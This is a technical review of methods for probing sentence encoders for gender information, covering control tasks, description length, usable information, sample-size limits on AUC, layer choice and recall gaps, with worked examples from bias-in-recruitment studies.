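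Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help. These results favour linear probes, but even a linear probe memorized a lot.

Random-label controls need adapting for sentence encoders because most biographies occur only once, so a random label for each biography would teach the probe nothing about the test set. The random labels must be assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a useful model, though its probes predict whether a language model's internal state leads to a correct answer. One control assigns the same random label to all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, which tests whether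 the probe can recognize positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe detects anything beyond position.

A control for gender could assign random labels by template, first name or author. For example, giving each of the 436 Twitter users a random gender would show how well an attacker can do by recognizing users. Shuffling gender labels within each occupation would preserve the share of women in it, so a probe that uses only occupation would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

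*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats control tasks as a standard baseline, but selectivity depends on the encoder as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels and was the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. An encoder that makes words easy to identify also makes random word labels easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since the same linear probe design had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, where words are harder to identify.

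If debiasing makes individual words harder to identify, selectivity can rise even though gender is exactly as easy to predict as before. Comparisons of an encoder before and after debiasing should therefore report accuracy on both the gender task and the control task, along with the difference.

### Description length

Two encoders can give the same probe accuracy even when the probe needs far more training examples for one than for the other. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) include this effort in the score by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings.

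Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings and the same probe, but only Alice has the gender labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice can send Bob that label in −log₂ p bits with an ideal code. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.9 and about 3.3 bits at 0.1. The total over all the texts is the probe's log loss in base 2.

The trouble is that Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its weights would take bits too. Online coding gets around this. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, at 1 bit each. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, using the same settings and random seed, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all n labels. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n and there are K classes, the total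 is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their embeddings)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

Suppose there are 1,600 texts, half of them about women, and each probe always gives its preferred answer a probability equal to its accuracy. At 90% accuracy, encoding a label then takes 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits on average.

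| Labels Bob has | Labels sent next | Encoder A: accuracy | Encoder A: bits | Encoder B: accuracy | Encoder B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 800 | 800 | 95% | 229 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | 1,600 | | 548 | | 1,037 |

Suppose that probes trained on all 1,600 labels then reach 95% accuracy on a separate test set with both encoders. The probes are equally accurate, but B's code is almost twice as long because its probe learned more slowly. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits.

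The baseline is lower when the classes are unequal. Among the surgeons, knowing only that 14.6% are women reduces the code length to 0.60 bits per label, so a probe that also needs 0.60 bits has extracted no gender information from the representations.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length separated real labels from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a neural probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was much longer for the random labels (302,000 bits against 173,000). Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

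A variational code, which directly includes the cost of encoding the probe's weights, gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which online codes gave much tighter estimates. Online codes are also easier to compute because they use an ordinary probe. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applied online coding to demographic attributes, and later researchers have applied description length to debiased encoders.

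A short code does not rule out problems with the texts themselves. If every biography of a woman contains "she", the probe will quickly learn to detect it and the code will be very short. Repeated names can also shorten the code if they appear in several blocks.

### Can an encoder add gender information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that much of this effort to restrain probes is misguided. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which for gender G and embedding E is

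I(G; E) = H(G) − H(G | E)

H(G) is the uncertainty about gender before seeing the embedding, which is 1 bit if the two classes are equally common, and H(G | E) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The encoder computes E only from the text X. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, I(G; E) therefore cannot be greater than I(G; X), which means the embedding cannot contain more information about gender than the text does.

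An encoder loses no information about gender if it gives every text a distinct embedding. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the text from the embedding, so the mutual information between gender and the embedding, I(G; E), would equal that between gender and the text, I(G; X). Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT and grammatical labels, but the same reasoning applies to gender.

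By this definition, debiasing by subtracting a few directions normally removes no gender information, because different texts still have at least slightly different embeddings. Prost and colleagues' strong debiasing is an exception because it makes "he" and "she" indistinguishable before the encoder processes the text.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's expected log loss is never below H(G | E), so H(G) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between G and E, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language.

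An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows the limits of the definition. They compared how much information about parts of speech they could get from multilingual BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its vectors also determine which word they stand for, but it did better in only five of eleven languages. They attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning from finite data. In practice, then, the probes were measuring how easy the information was to extract, and the researchers end the paper by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

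Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had such a definition. They start by choosing a family V of allowed predictors, which must include constant guesses. The usable information about gender in the embedding is

I_V(E → G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G | E)

Here H_V(G | E) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V achieves using the embedding, and H_V(G) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, their difference, H_V(G) − H_V(G | E), is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the difference is how much the best linear probe improves on a constant guess. For example, if the two classes are equally common and the best linear probe has a loss of 0.29 bits, the embedding has 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of linearly usable gender information.

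Xu and colleagues use encryption to show why the restriction matters. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption makes the information usable without increasing the mutual information. Similarly, an encoder can make gender easier for a linear classifier to use, and debiasing can make it harder, without changing the mutual information.

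I think this reply succeeds, because programs that receive embeddings also have limited computing power and limited data.

Every result holds only for the chosen family of predictors. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues found that representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one kind of neural network usually leaked more of it to other kinds.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) narrows the disagreement further. It revises the mutual-information approach to allow for imperfect probes and finite data, and under this approach processing can increase information. A gender probe's score is likewise best read as a measure of how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract gender from a given amount of data.

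### Factual gender and stereotypes

A high probe score may not indicate a fault in the encoder, even if it passes every control. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring", a language model needs the gender of "she" to refer to the same person consistently later. A translation system needs it to choose between masculine and feminine forms in many languages.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to remove stereotypes from BERT and ELECTRA, a related model, while keeping this factual gender. They measured the stereotype of a noun by masking the pronoun in a sentence and comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "he" and "she":

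stereotype = log[P(he)/P(she)] with the noun visible − log[P(he)/P(she)] with the noun masked

Zero means that the noun makes no difference, and negative values mean that it makes "she" more likely. In BERT base, "nurse" scored −2.85.

They then trained a probe to estimate the gender stereotype of a visible noun and the gender of a visible pronoun from the vectors of masked words. The probe rotates the vectors into new coordinates shared by both tasks and learns a separate weight for each coordinate in each task. Most of the weights shrink to nearly zero, so the remaining ones show which coordinates contain each kind of gender information.

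The training and test sets shared no profession nouns, so the probe could not simply memorize that nurses are stereotypically female. On the test nouns, its estimates of factual gender correlated at 0.93 or higher with the true values in all three models. For stereotypes, the correlation was 0.88 in BERT base, 0.95 in BERT large and 0.45 in ELECTRA.

The basic filter deletes every coordinate with a noticeable weight for stereotypes. A gentler version keeps those that matter more for factual gender than for stereotypes. The table shows the results of filtering only the top layer. The noun columns give the average squared stereotype score, which should be low for 104 neutral nouns and high for 26 gendered nouns such as "queen". The last column shows how often the model correctly filled in a masked pronoun in paragraphs that usually gave the person's name.

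| Model and filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no filter | 0.504 | 6.177 | 73.2% |
| BERT base, basic filter | 0.136 | 2.914 | 63.2% |
| BERT base, factual gender kept | 0.184 | 3.780 | 65.9% |
| BERT large, no filter | 0.099 | 1.363 | 79.9% |
| BERT large, basic filter | 0.051 | 0.701 | 69.0% |
| BERT large, factual gender kept | 0.057 | 1.156 | 75.4% |
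| ELECTRA, no filter | 0.367 | 1.360 | 65.2% |
| ELECTRA, basic filter | 0.124 | 0.100 | 50.6% |
| ELECTRA, factual gender kept | 0.186 | 0.901 | 70.0% |

Both filters reduced stereotypes in every model, but the one that kept factual gender information did less harm to pronoun accuracy. The difference was largest in ELECTRA. The basic filter, which removed gender information indiscriminately, lowered the model's accuracy on female pronouns from 62.4% to 28.0% and raised its accuracy on male pronouns from 68.0% to 73.1%. With the filter that kept factual gender, accuracy on female pronouns was 64.2%.

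The separation was incomplete because keeping factual gender also kept somewhat more of the stereotype. These figures measure the models' word predictions, not how well a new probe could recover stereotypes from the filtered vectors.

Limisiewicz and Mareček say that a classifier could still easily retrieve a person's gender from a CV after filtering. A gender probe on ordinary biographies would therefore probably score high even if the filtering had worked perfectly. A fairer evaluation would use two probes, one for the gender of pronouns, which should stay accurate, and one for the stereotypes of unseen neutral nouns, which should fall to chance.

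Limisiewicz and Mareček warn against using their method, which keeps factual gender information, to predict professions from biographies. Women and men are unevenly distributed across professions, so a classifier trained on the filtered embeddings would learn to rely on gender.

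## Sample size and test texts behind a chance-level score

A gender probe may score near chance on a debiased encoder because the debiasing worked, because few of the test texts reveal anyone's gender, or because there were too few texts to detect a weak signal. Hai and Li imagine an auditor who probes one model three times. The AUC is 1.0 when every sentence has a gender marker, 0.70 when about seven in ten sentences have none, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer markers. The model is the same each time, so the 0.55 score is not evidence that it lacks gender information.

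### How unmarked texts lower the AUC

Hai and Li assume that a fraction α of the texts contains a gender marker. The embeddings of these texts form two normal distributions of the same shape, one for women and one for men, with centres s standard deviations apart in the direction that separates them best. The embeddings of the remaining texts form a third distribution halfway between these two and carry no information about the texts' gender labels.

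When the probe compares a random woman's text with a random man's, there are three cases:

- Both texts have a marker, with probability α². Their scores differ by s on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.
- Only one text has a marker, with probability 2α(1 − α). The two centres are then only s/2 apart, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
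- Neither text has a marker, with probability (1 − α)². The ranking is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the highest AUC that a linear probe can reach:

AUCmax = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If 30% of the texts have markers and s is large, both Φ terms are nearly 1, and the maximum is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Even an encoder that represents every marker perfectly cannot score higher on these texts. The maximum accuracy is lower, at 65%, because the best classifier gets all of the marked texts and half of the others right.

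When every text has a marker, the AUC reduces to Φ(s/√2), where s is the distance between women's and men's texts in standard deviations. This is practically 1 for any large s, so debiasing could reduce s from 13 to 5 and the AUC would still round to 1.000. Gender-swapped sentence pairs are therefore a poor way to measure partial debiasing unless the researcher reports s itself.

The obvious estimate of s can be too high because random differences in hundreds of dimensions add up. In a simulation with 300 texts, 768-dimensional embeddings and no difference between the groups, it was 3.24. Hai and Li instead estimate the difference between the centres separately on two halves of the data and combine the two estimates. Random differences in one half rarely match those in the other, so the estimate of s falls to 0.50.

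### Why a nonlinear probe has the same ceiling

A more powerful classifier might seem to be the obvious remedy for a weak score, but under these assumptions it cannot help. The best way to rank embeddings is by how much more common each one is among women's texts than among men's. If v is an embedding's position along the line from the male centre to the female centre, suitably scaled, this ratio is

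[αe^(v/2 − s²/8) + (1 − α)] / [αe^(−v/2 − s²/8) + (1 − α)]

As v increases, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the ratio always rises. Ranking texts by the ratio therefore gives the same order as ranking them by v, which a linear probe can already do.

Hai and Li also compared the probes on real embeddings in 72 settings, covering six models, four attributes (gender, race, religion and age) and three values of α, with 300 texts each. A small neural network typically scored 0.015 below the linear probe, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary scored 0.068 below it. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings. With so few texts, the more flexible probes mostly fitted noise.

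This result does not carry over to debiased encoders. The proof requires the women's and men's clouds to differ only in their centres, and some debiasing methods align the centres but leave other differences. After LEACE, for example, a neural network could still predict gender almost perfectly. A nonlinear probe is therefore worth running on a debiased encoder if there are enough texts to train it.

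### The test on six language models

Hai and Li tested the formula on the same six non-debiased models that had reached an AUC of 1.000 on gender-swapped sentences. Of the 300 template sentences in the new test, 30% had markers such as "woman". The rest were about a "person" or an "individual" and had random gender labels.

| Model | Estimated s | AUC, all texts marked | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
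| GPT-2 Small | 10.39 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.15 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.43 | 1.000 | 0.691 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.68 | 1.000 | 0.715 |
| BERT-base | 13.27 | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.27 | 1.000 | 0.686 |

The scores in the last column are 0.04 to 0.08 below the ceiling of 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the gap to limited training data. This is plausible because each probe was trained on about 240 sentences, only about 72 of which had markers.

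They also varied α over nine values and predicted the resulting curve from the s they had estimated on fully marked texts. For gender, the average error ranged from 0.018 for GPT-2 Small to 0.048 for BERT. This is a good test of how unmarked texts dilute the score, but a weak test of the role of s, because the curve hardly changes once s is above about 6.6. When they instead chose s to fit the curves, the gender values were between 3.0 and 4.4, far below the direct estimates, which means the trained probes performed as if the two groups were much closer together than they were.

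The role of s matters more for a debiased encoder, where s may be small. The evidence for this case comes from simulated data, where the formula was accurate to within 0.006 when the best direction was given in advance.

### Sampling error near chance

With 50 women's texts and 50 men's texts, the standard deviation of the AUC for a probe that detects no gender information is

σ₀ = √[101 / (12 × 50 × 50)] ≈ 0.058

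An AUC of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above chance. A useless probe would score at least that high in about 19% of tests, and a probe with a true AUC of 0.60 would score 0.55 or lower about as often, so we can't tell from this score whether the probe is useless or has a true AUC of 0.60.

Small samples can produce much more misleading scores. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging researchers, cites work in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class datasets with meaningless labels.

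Cross-validation adds variation, so Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4. With 100 texts, this raises the AUC needed for significance at the 5% level from about 0.595 to 0.634. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain the added variation in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. Each text affects the result once when a probe scores it and again when it helps train the probes that score other texts. The scores are therefore correlated, and formulas for a fixed probe omit the variance that comes from training.

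Hai and Li suggest using a single held-out test set as an alternative, because σ₀ is then exact. This is usually worse when texts are scarce. If a researcher has 300 texts and holds out 60, σ₀ is 0.075. Five-fold cross-validation also trains each probe on 240 texts, but it scores all 300, and the corrected standard deviation is 0.047.

*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling scores from different folds can bias the AUC downward. For example, if the researcher holds out one text at a time, holding out a woman's text leaves slightly fewer women's texts in the training set, so the probe's scores shift slightly towards "man" just when it scores a woman's text. Averaging the AUCs of separate folds avoids this bias but increases the variance in small datasets. The paper recommends holding out every possible pair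 of one text from each class, which requires far more training runs. Hai and Li pooled their scores, but on random noise their average AUC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, so the bias was small in their set-up.

### How many texts a test needs

A test can detect gender information reliably only if the best possible AUC is far enough above 0.5. Hai and Li express this as

AUCmax − 1/2 ≥ (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) σ₀

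δ is the accepted rate of false alarms, γ is the accepted rate of misses, and each z is the corresponding point on the normal distribution. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the z values are 1.645 and 0.842. With n test texts, half of them about women, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n).

Solving for α gives the smallest share of marked texts at which the test works. There are two approximations:

- When s is small, α* ≈ 2.05(z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/(s√n).
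- When s is above about 6, α* ≈ (z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ)/√(3n), whatever the exact value of s.

The paper's abstract gives only the small-s formula, which is badly wrong for ordinary encoders. For BERT, with s = 13.27 and 300 texts, that formula gives a threshold of 2.2%, while the full equation gives about 8.7%.

Solving the same condition for n gives the number of test texts the best possible probe would need at the same error rates. The table shows rough values. An ordinary encoder has a large s. The s = 1 columns describe an encoder that debiasing has changed a lot but not completely. A probe on fully marked texts would still have an AUC of 0.76 for this encoder.

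| Texts with a marker | Best AUC, large s | Texts needed | Best AUC, s = 1 | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 0.581 | 310 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 0.527 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 | 0.514 | 11,000 |

Cross-validation with the 1.4 correction roughly doubles these numbers. Trained probes need even more texts because they have to learn the right direction from data. In simulations, they needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share of marked texts, α*, to reach the same detection rate. Since α* is proportional to 1/√n, detecting the original share would take four to six times as many texts.

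One check is to run the original encoder on the same texts. If its probe is also near chance, the texts or the sample size are the cause, and the debiased encoder's score is weak evidence about the debiasing. Success with the original encoder does not rule out these problems, however. With 1,000 texts, 5% of them marked, an ideal probe would probably detect gender in the original encoder and miss it in the debiased one.

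Using only marked texts solves much of this problem. With α = 1 and s = 1, about 30 test texts would be enough for the best possible probe. Fully marked texts are therefore very good for checking a claim that debiasing has removed gender information, though they are useless for ranking ordinary encoders. However, they test only for stated gender, so an encoder could pass while still associating "nurse" with women.

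A chance-level result is more informative with an upper limit. An AUC of 0.51 on 5,000 women's and 5,000 men's texts rules out a true AUC above about 0.52 for that probe, at the one-sided 95% level. An AUC of 0.55 on 100 texts rules out only values above about 0.65. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, similarly treats all its null results as evidence of absence only for effects that the design could have detected.

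The sample size in these calculations must be the number of independent texts. The same study used 195 probe questions from only 75 prompts, and according to the paper, its detection limit would be considerably worse if calculated from the number of prompts. Several biographies of one person, or many tweets by one user, are also not independent.

*On the data requirements of probing* gives an earlier method for estimating how much data it takes to confirm a difference between two probes' scores, such as an encoder's scores before and after debiasing. The researcher runs a small pilot study, takes half of the observed difference as the acceptable error, and calculates the training set size from a theoretical bound. In the paper's experiments, the recommended sizes gave at least an 80% chance of confirming the difference. But the bound greatly undercounts the possible probes, because it multiplies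 the number of weights by the number of values each can take instead of counting their combinations, so the sizes are better treated as a rule of thumb.

### Which layer to probe

A probe applied to the wrong layer can also miss gender information. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes to predict the gender of the name signed at the end of a message. At layer 0, before the language model had processed the tokens in context, accuracy was about 50%, so probing only that layer would have revealed no gender information. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 and stayed between 61% and 68% in most later layers.

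Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for all four attributes. The layer hardly mattered when all the texts had markers. When only 30% had them, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second. Hai and Li attribute this to the signal coming from individual words, which early layers represent most directly. Part of the gain may be luck, since the highest of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat the last one even if all the layers are equally good.

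One study that used template sentences advises never probing the last layer, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that gender in real biographies was easiest to extract from the final layer. They measured description length in BERT, RoBERTa and the retrieval encoder JINA, and the result held for all three. In some of the later middle layers, gender was harder to extract than from an untrained network. Both studies included BERT-base, so the difference probably comes from the texts or the measure. Biographies are longer than template sentences and contain many clues that a model can combine, which might make gender easier to extract from late layers. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

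The layer to probe in a debiased sentence encoder is the one the application uses, which is often the last, whether or not it gives the highest score. Other layers matter too if users can access them. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer outperformed the final one on nearly every embedding task, by 2% to 16% on average, which gives users a reason to switch to an earlier layer. A debiasing method that removes gender information only from the final layer would not protect users who switch.

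### From template sentences to real texts

Template sentences make gender unusually easy to detect. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase some of their marked sentences and kept only the pairs that still contained the markers. The estimated s for gender fell from 10.4 to 5.3 in GPT-2 Small, from 16.4 to 9.3 in GPT-2 Large and from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen, but the AUC was still at least 0.984. Natural sentences would probably vary more than these paraphrases. The paraphrases also had no neutral counterparts, so the experiment did not test the formula at lower values of α.

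A bigger difficulty is that texts without gender markers are rarely neutral. Hai and Li labeled their neutral sentences at random, so the labels carried no information, and probes trained on those sentences alone failed in all 72 tests. But the sentences mentioned occupations. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences separated 160 neutral ones by whether the occupation was stereotypically male or female, with an AUC of 0.688 to 0.873, depending on the model.

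Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences predicted the stereotypes perfectly, but they could have done so by recognizing occupations from their training sentences. There were only 16 occupations, each appeared in several templates, and the cross-validation did not group templates by occupation. The first probe could not have relied on recognizing occupations, because its training sentences paired them with both genders.

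In real biographies, gender is correlated with occupation, so the labels of unmarked texts are not random. Hai and Li imitated this by making the labels of neutral sentences match the occupation's stereotype 75% of the time. With very few marked texts, the AUC then levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. The ceiling of 0.755 for 30% marked texts therefore does not apply to ordinary biographies, and counting pronouns understates how much gender information these biographies contain. Running a separate probe on the unmarked texts would show how much of the signal comes from associations such as occupation.

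## Comparing probe results for women and men

Researchers often report a probe's results separately for women and men, because a single score can hide a large difference between them. They use "gender gap" both for a task probe's TPR gap and for the difference between the shares of women and men that a gender probe classifies correctly. The TPR gap can affect whom a recruiter finds, while the gender probe's gap depends mainly on its cut-off.

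### The TPR gap and two ways to summarise it

For an occupation y, De-Arteaga and colleagues define the true positive rate (TPR) of each gender and the gap between them as

TPR(women, y) = P(predicted occupation is y | woman, true occupation is y)

gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

Their simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of words, identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −0.165 (women's rate minus men's). This multiplies the ratio of women to men by 0.545/0.71, so women's share falls from 14.6% of all the surgeons to 11.6% of those identified. Applying a second classifier with the same rates to that group would reduce it to about 9%. Surgeons were typical of the wider pattern. Across three ways of representing the text, with and without gender markers, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was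 between 0.71 and 0.86.

Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so comparing encoders requires a summary. He and colleagues report two. The overall gap is the absolute difference between men's and women's TPR with all occupations pooled. Since each biography has one true occupation, this is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's. The root-mean-square (RMS) gap starts from the separate gaps of the |C| occupations:

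RMS gap = √[ (1/|C|) Σ gap(y)² ]

Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men in each of three occupations.

| Occupation | Women identified | Men identified | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 70 | +0.20 |
| Surgeon | 60 | 80 | −0.20 |
| Teacher | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| All three | 225 of 300 | 225 of 300 | 0 |

The overall gap is zero because the gaps for nurses and surgeons cancel out. Squaring removes their signs, so the RMS gap is √[(0.04 + 0.04 + 0)/3] = 0.163.

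The overall gap can also be large even when no occupation has a gap. Suppose a classifier identifies 90% of nurses and 70% of surgeons, whatever their gender, and 80% of the women are nurses while 80% of the men are surgeons. Its accuracy is then 86% for women and 74% for men. The 12-point difference arises only because nurses are easier to identify and more of the women are nurses.

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) chose the RMS over a plain average in *What's in a Name?* because they cared more about reducing large gaps. For example, gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as gaps of 0.3, 0 and 0, but the RMS is 0.10 for the first set and 0.17 for the second. The paper also reports the largest single gap, for worst-case analysis. The RMS does not show which gender does worse, so a reader also needs the separate gaps.

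A classifier can have no TPR gap between women and men in any occupation and still favor some women over others. For example, it could identify equal shares of female and male surgeons but do much worse with women whose biographies are stereotypically feminine. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) assumes that a fair occupation classifier should also have no association with inferred gender norms.

### How the cut-off creates a recall gap

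A gender probe gives each text a score and labels it "woman" if the score is above a cut-off. Its recall for women is the share of women it labels correctly, and likewise for men. Suppose women's scores are normally distributed around +0.675 and men's around −0.675, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at zero, recall is Φ(0.675) = 75% for both.

Lowering the cut-off to −0.2 raises recall to Φ(0.875) = 81% for women and reduces it to Φ(0.475) = 68% for men. This creates a 13-point gap in recall, but with equal numbers of women and men, accuracy falls only from 75.0% to 74.6%. The AUC is still 0.83 because the order of the scores is the same, and the embeddings are also unchanged.

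Ordinary training moves the cut-off whenever the classes differ in size. In this example, training with log loss puts the cut-off at ln(men/women)/1.35, where 1.35 is the distance between the two centres. If 54% of the training texts are about men, as in Bias in Bios, the cut-off rises to about 0.12. Recall is then 79% for men and 71% for women, although the encoder represents both equally well.

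A researcher can almost always remove a recall gap by moving the cut-off. As the cut-off moves from the lowest score to the highest, recall for women falls from 100% to zero while recall for men rises from zero to 100%, so at some point the two are practically equal. A recall gap is therefore poor evidence that an encoder represents one gender better. Researchers comparing two encoders would do better to choose the equal-recall cut-off on validation data and report both recalls on the test set, along with the AUC.

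Using the same threshold for female and male surgeons does not easily remove the TPR gap. If women's scores are generally lower, a smaller share of them will pass any threshold. The size of the gap, however, depends on the threshold. If the surgeon scores are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises the TPR from 71% to 94% for men and from 54.5% to 87% for women. The gap shrinks from 16.5 points to about 7, but more people who are not surgeons are labelled as surgeons. A smaller TPR gap may therefore mean only that a classifier assigns the label more often.

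### Recall by gender in nine embedding models

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared gender recall across nine embedding models, none of them debiased. They used FairCVdb, a gender-balanced set of 24,000 synthetic CVs, with 4,800 held out for testing. Each CV includes a short biography in original and scrubbed versions.

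With the original biographies, accuracy was between 0.969 and 0.995, and no recall gap exceeded 0.015. The table shows the results after scrubbing. The gap is women's recall minus men's.

| Embedding model | Accuracy | Recall, women | Recall, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.799 | −0.110 |
| GloVe | 0.757 | 0.788 | 0.727 | +0.061 |
| BERT | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.778 | −0.009 |
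| RoBERTa | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.771 | −0.006 |
| MPNet | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.810 | −0.081 |
| MPNet, tuned for sentences | 0.754 | 0.770 | 0.738 | +0.032 |
| MiniLM, tuned for sentences | 0.749 | 0.781 | 0.718 | +0.063 |
| OpenAI large | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.830 | −0.056 |
| OpenAI small | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.000 |

The classifier recognised men more often with five models and women more often with three. With about 2,400 test CVs per gender, sampling error alone could produce gaps of up to about 0.025, which is enough to explain the gaps for BERT and RoBERTa but not those for the other six models.

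Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys suggest that the embedding models may encode gender associations differently, but the cut-off is a simpler explanation. If the scores are normal with equal spread, a shift of only 0.17 standard deviations accounts for the fastText gap, the largest in the table. The cut-off would also explain why the gaps were small with the original biographies, where the two groups are far apart and few scores lie near it. The AUCs, or the spread over repeated training runs, would help decide between the two explanations.

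The accuracies come from a neural network with several layers, not a linear probe, and its input included structured CV features such as education and experience as well as the embedding. A classifier trained on the structured features alone would show how much they contribute. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic CVs may contain fewer and more predictable clues to gender than real ones.

The same study measures a third kind of gap, in recall when ranking applicants. The researchers trained networks to predict suitability scores that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased by gender. They took the 100 best applicants by the unbiased scores and counted how many were in each network's top 100. With scrubbed biographies, the networks recovered a larger share of the men than of the women for all nine models, including the three with which the gender classifier recognised women more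 often. With GloVe, for example, the network recovered 81.6% of the men and 60.8% of the women.

The direction of a gender classifier's recall gap therefore does not show which gender the ranking disadvantages. Men probably came out ahead every time because the training scores were biased. Small differences between models in this test are unreliable, because the top 100 contains only about 50 people of each gender, so one applicant changes a recall by about two points.

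### A male default in Dutch BERT

*Is She Even Relevant?* interprets differences in recall as evidence about how a model represents gender. The researchers trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They fitted a linear support vector machine to the vectors of gendered words such as "vader" (father) and "dochter" (daughter), keeping all occurrences of a word on the same side of each split. The classifier's accuracy was above 0.92.

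The paper gives recall by gender for much weaker classifiers, each using only one of the 768 numbers in a vector. Recall for male words was high for many of these numbers, while recall for female words ranged from below 0.1 to 0.74. The researchers conclude that male is the model's default, spread widely across the vector, and that female information is stored in fewer places.

Class imbalance could produce the same pattern. The training data had 5,170 occurrences of male words and 4,798 of female words. A support vector machine that finds almost no signal in its input does best by labeling every word male, the majority class. Recall would then be near 100% for male words and near zero for female words, even if the number it used contained no gender information. Repeating the test with exactly equal classes, or reporting the AUC for each number, would separate the two explanations.

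The paper's second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers wrote sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the vector of the job word fell on the male or the female side of the gender direction. They counted the result as correct if it matched the gender of the sentence's subject. For men, accuracy was 93% in jobs that mostly men do and 40% in jobs that mostly women do. For women, it was 78% in mostly female jobs and 46% in mostly male ones.

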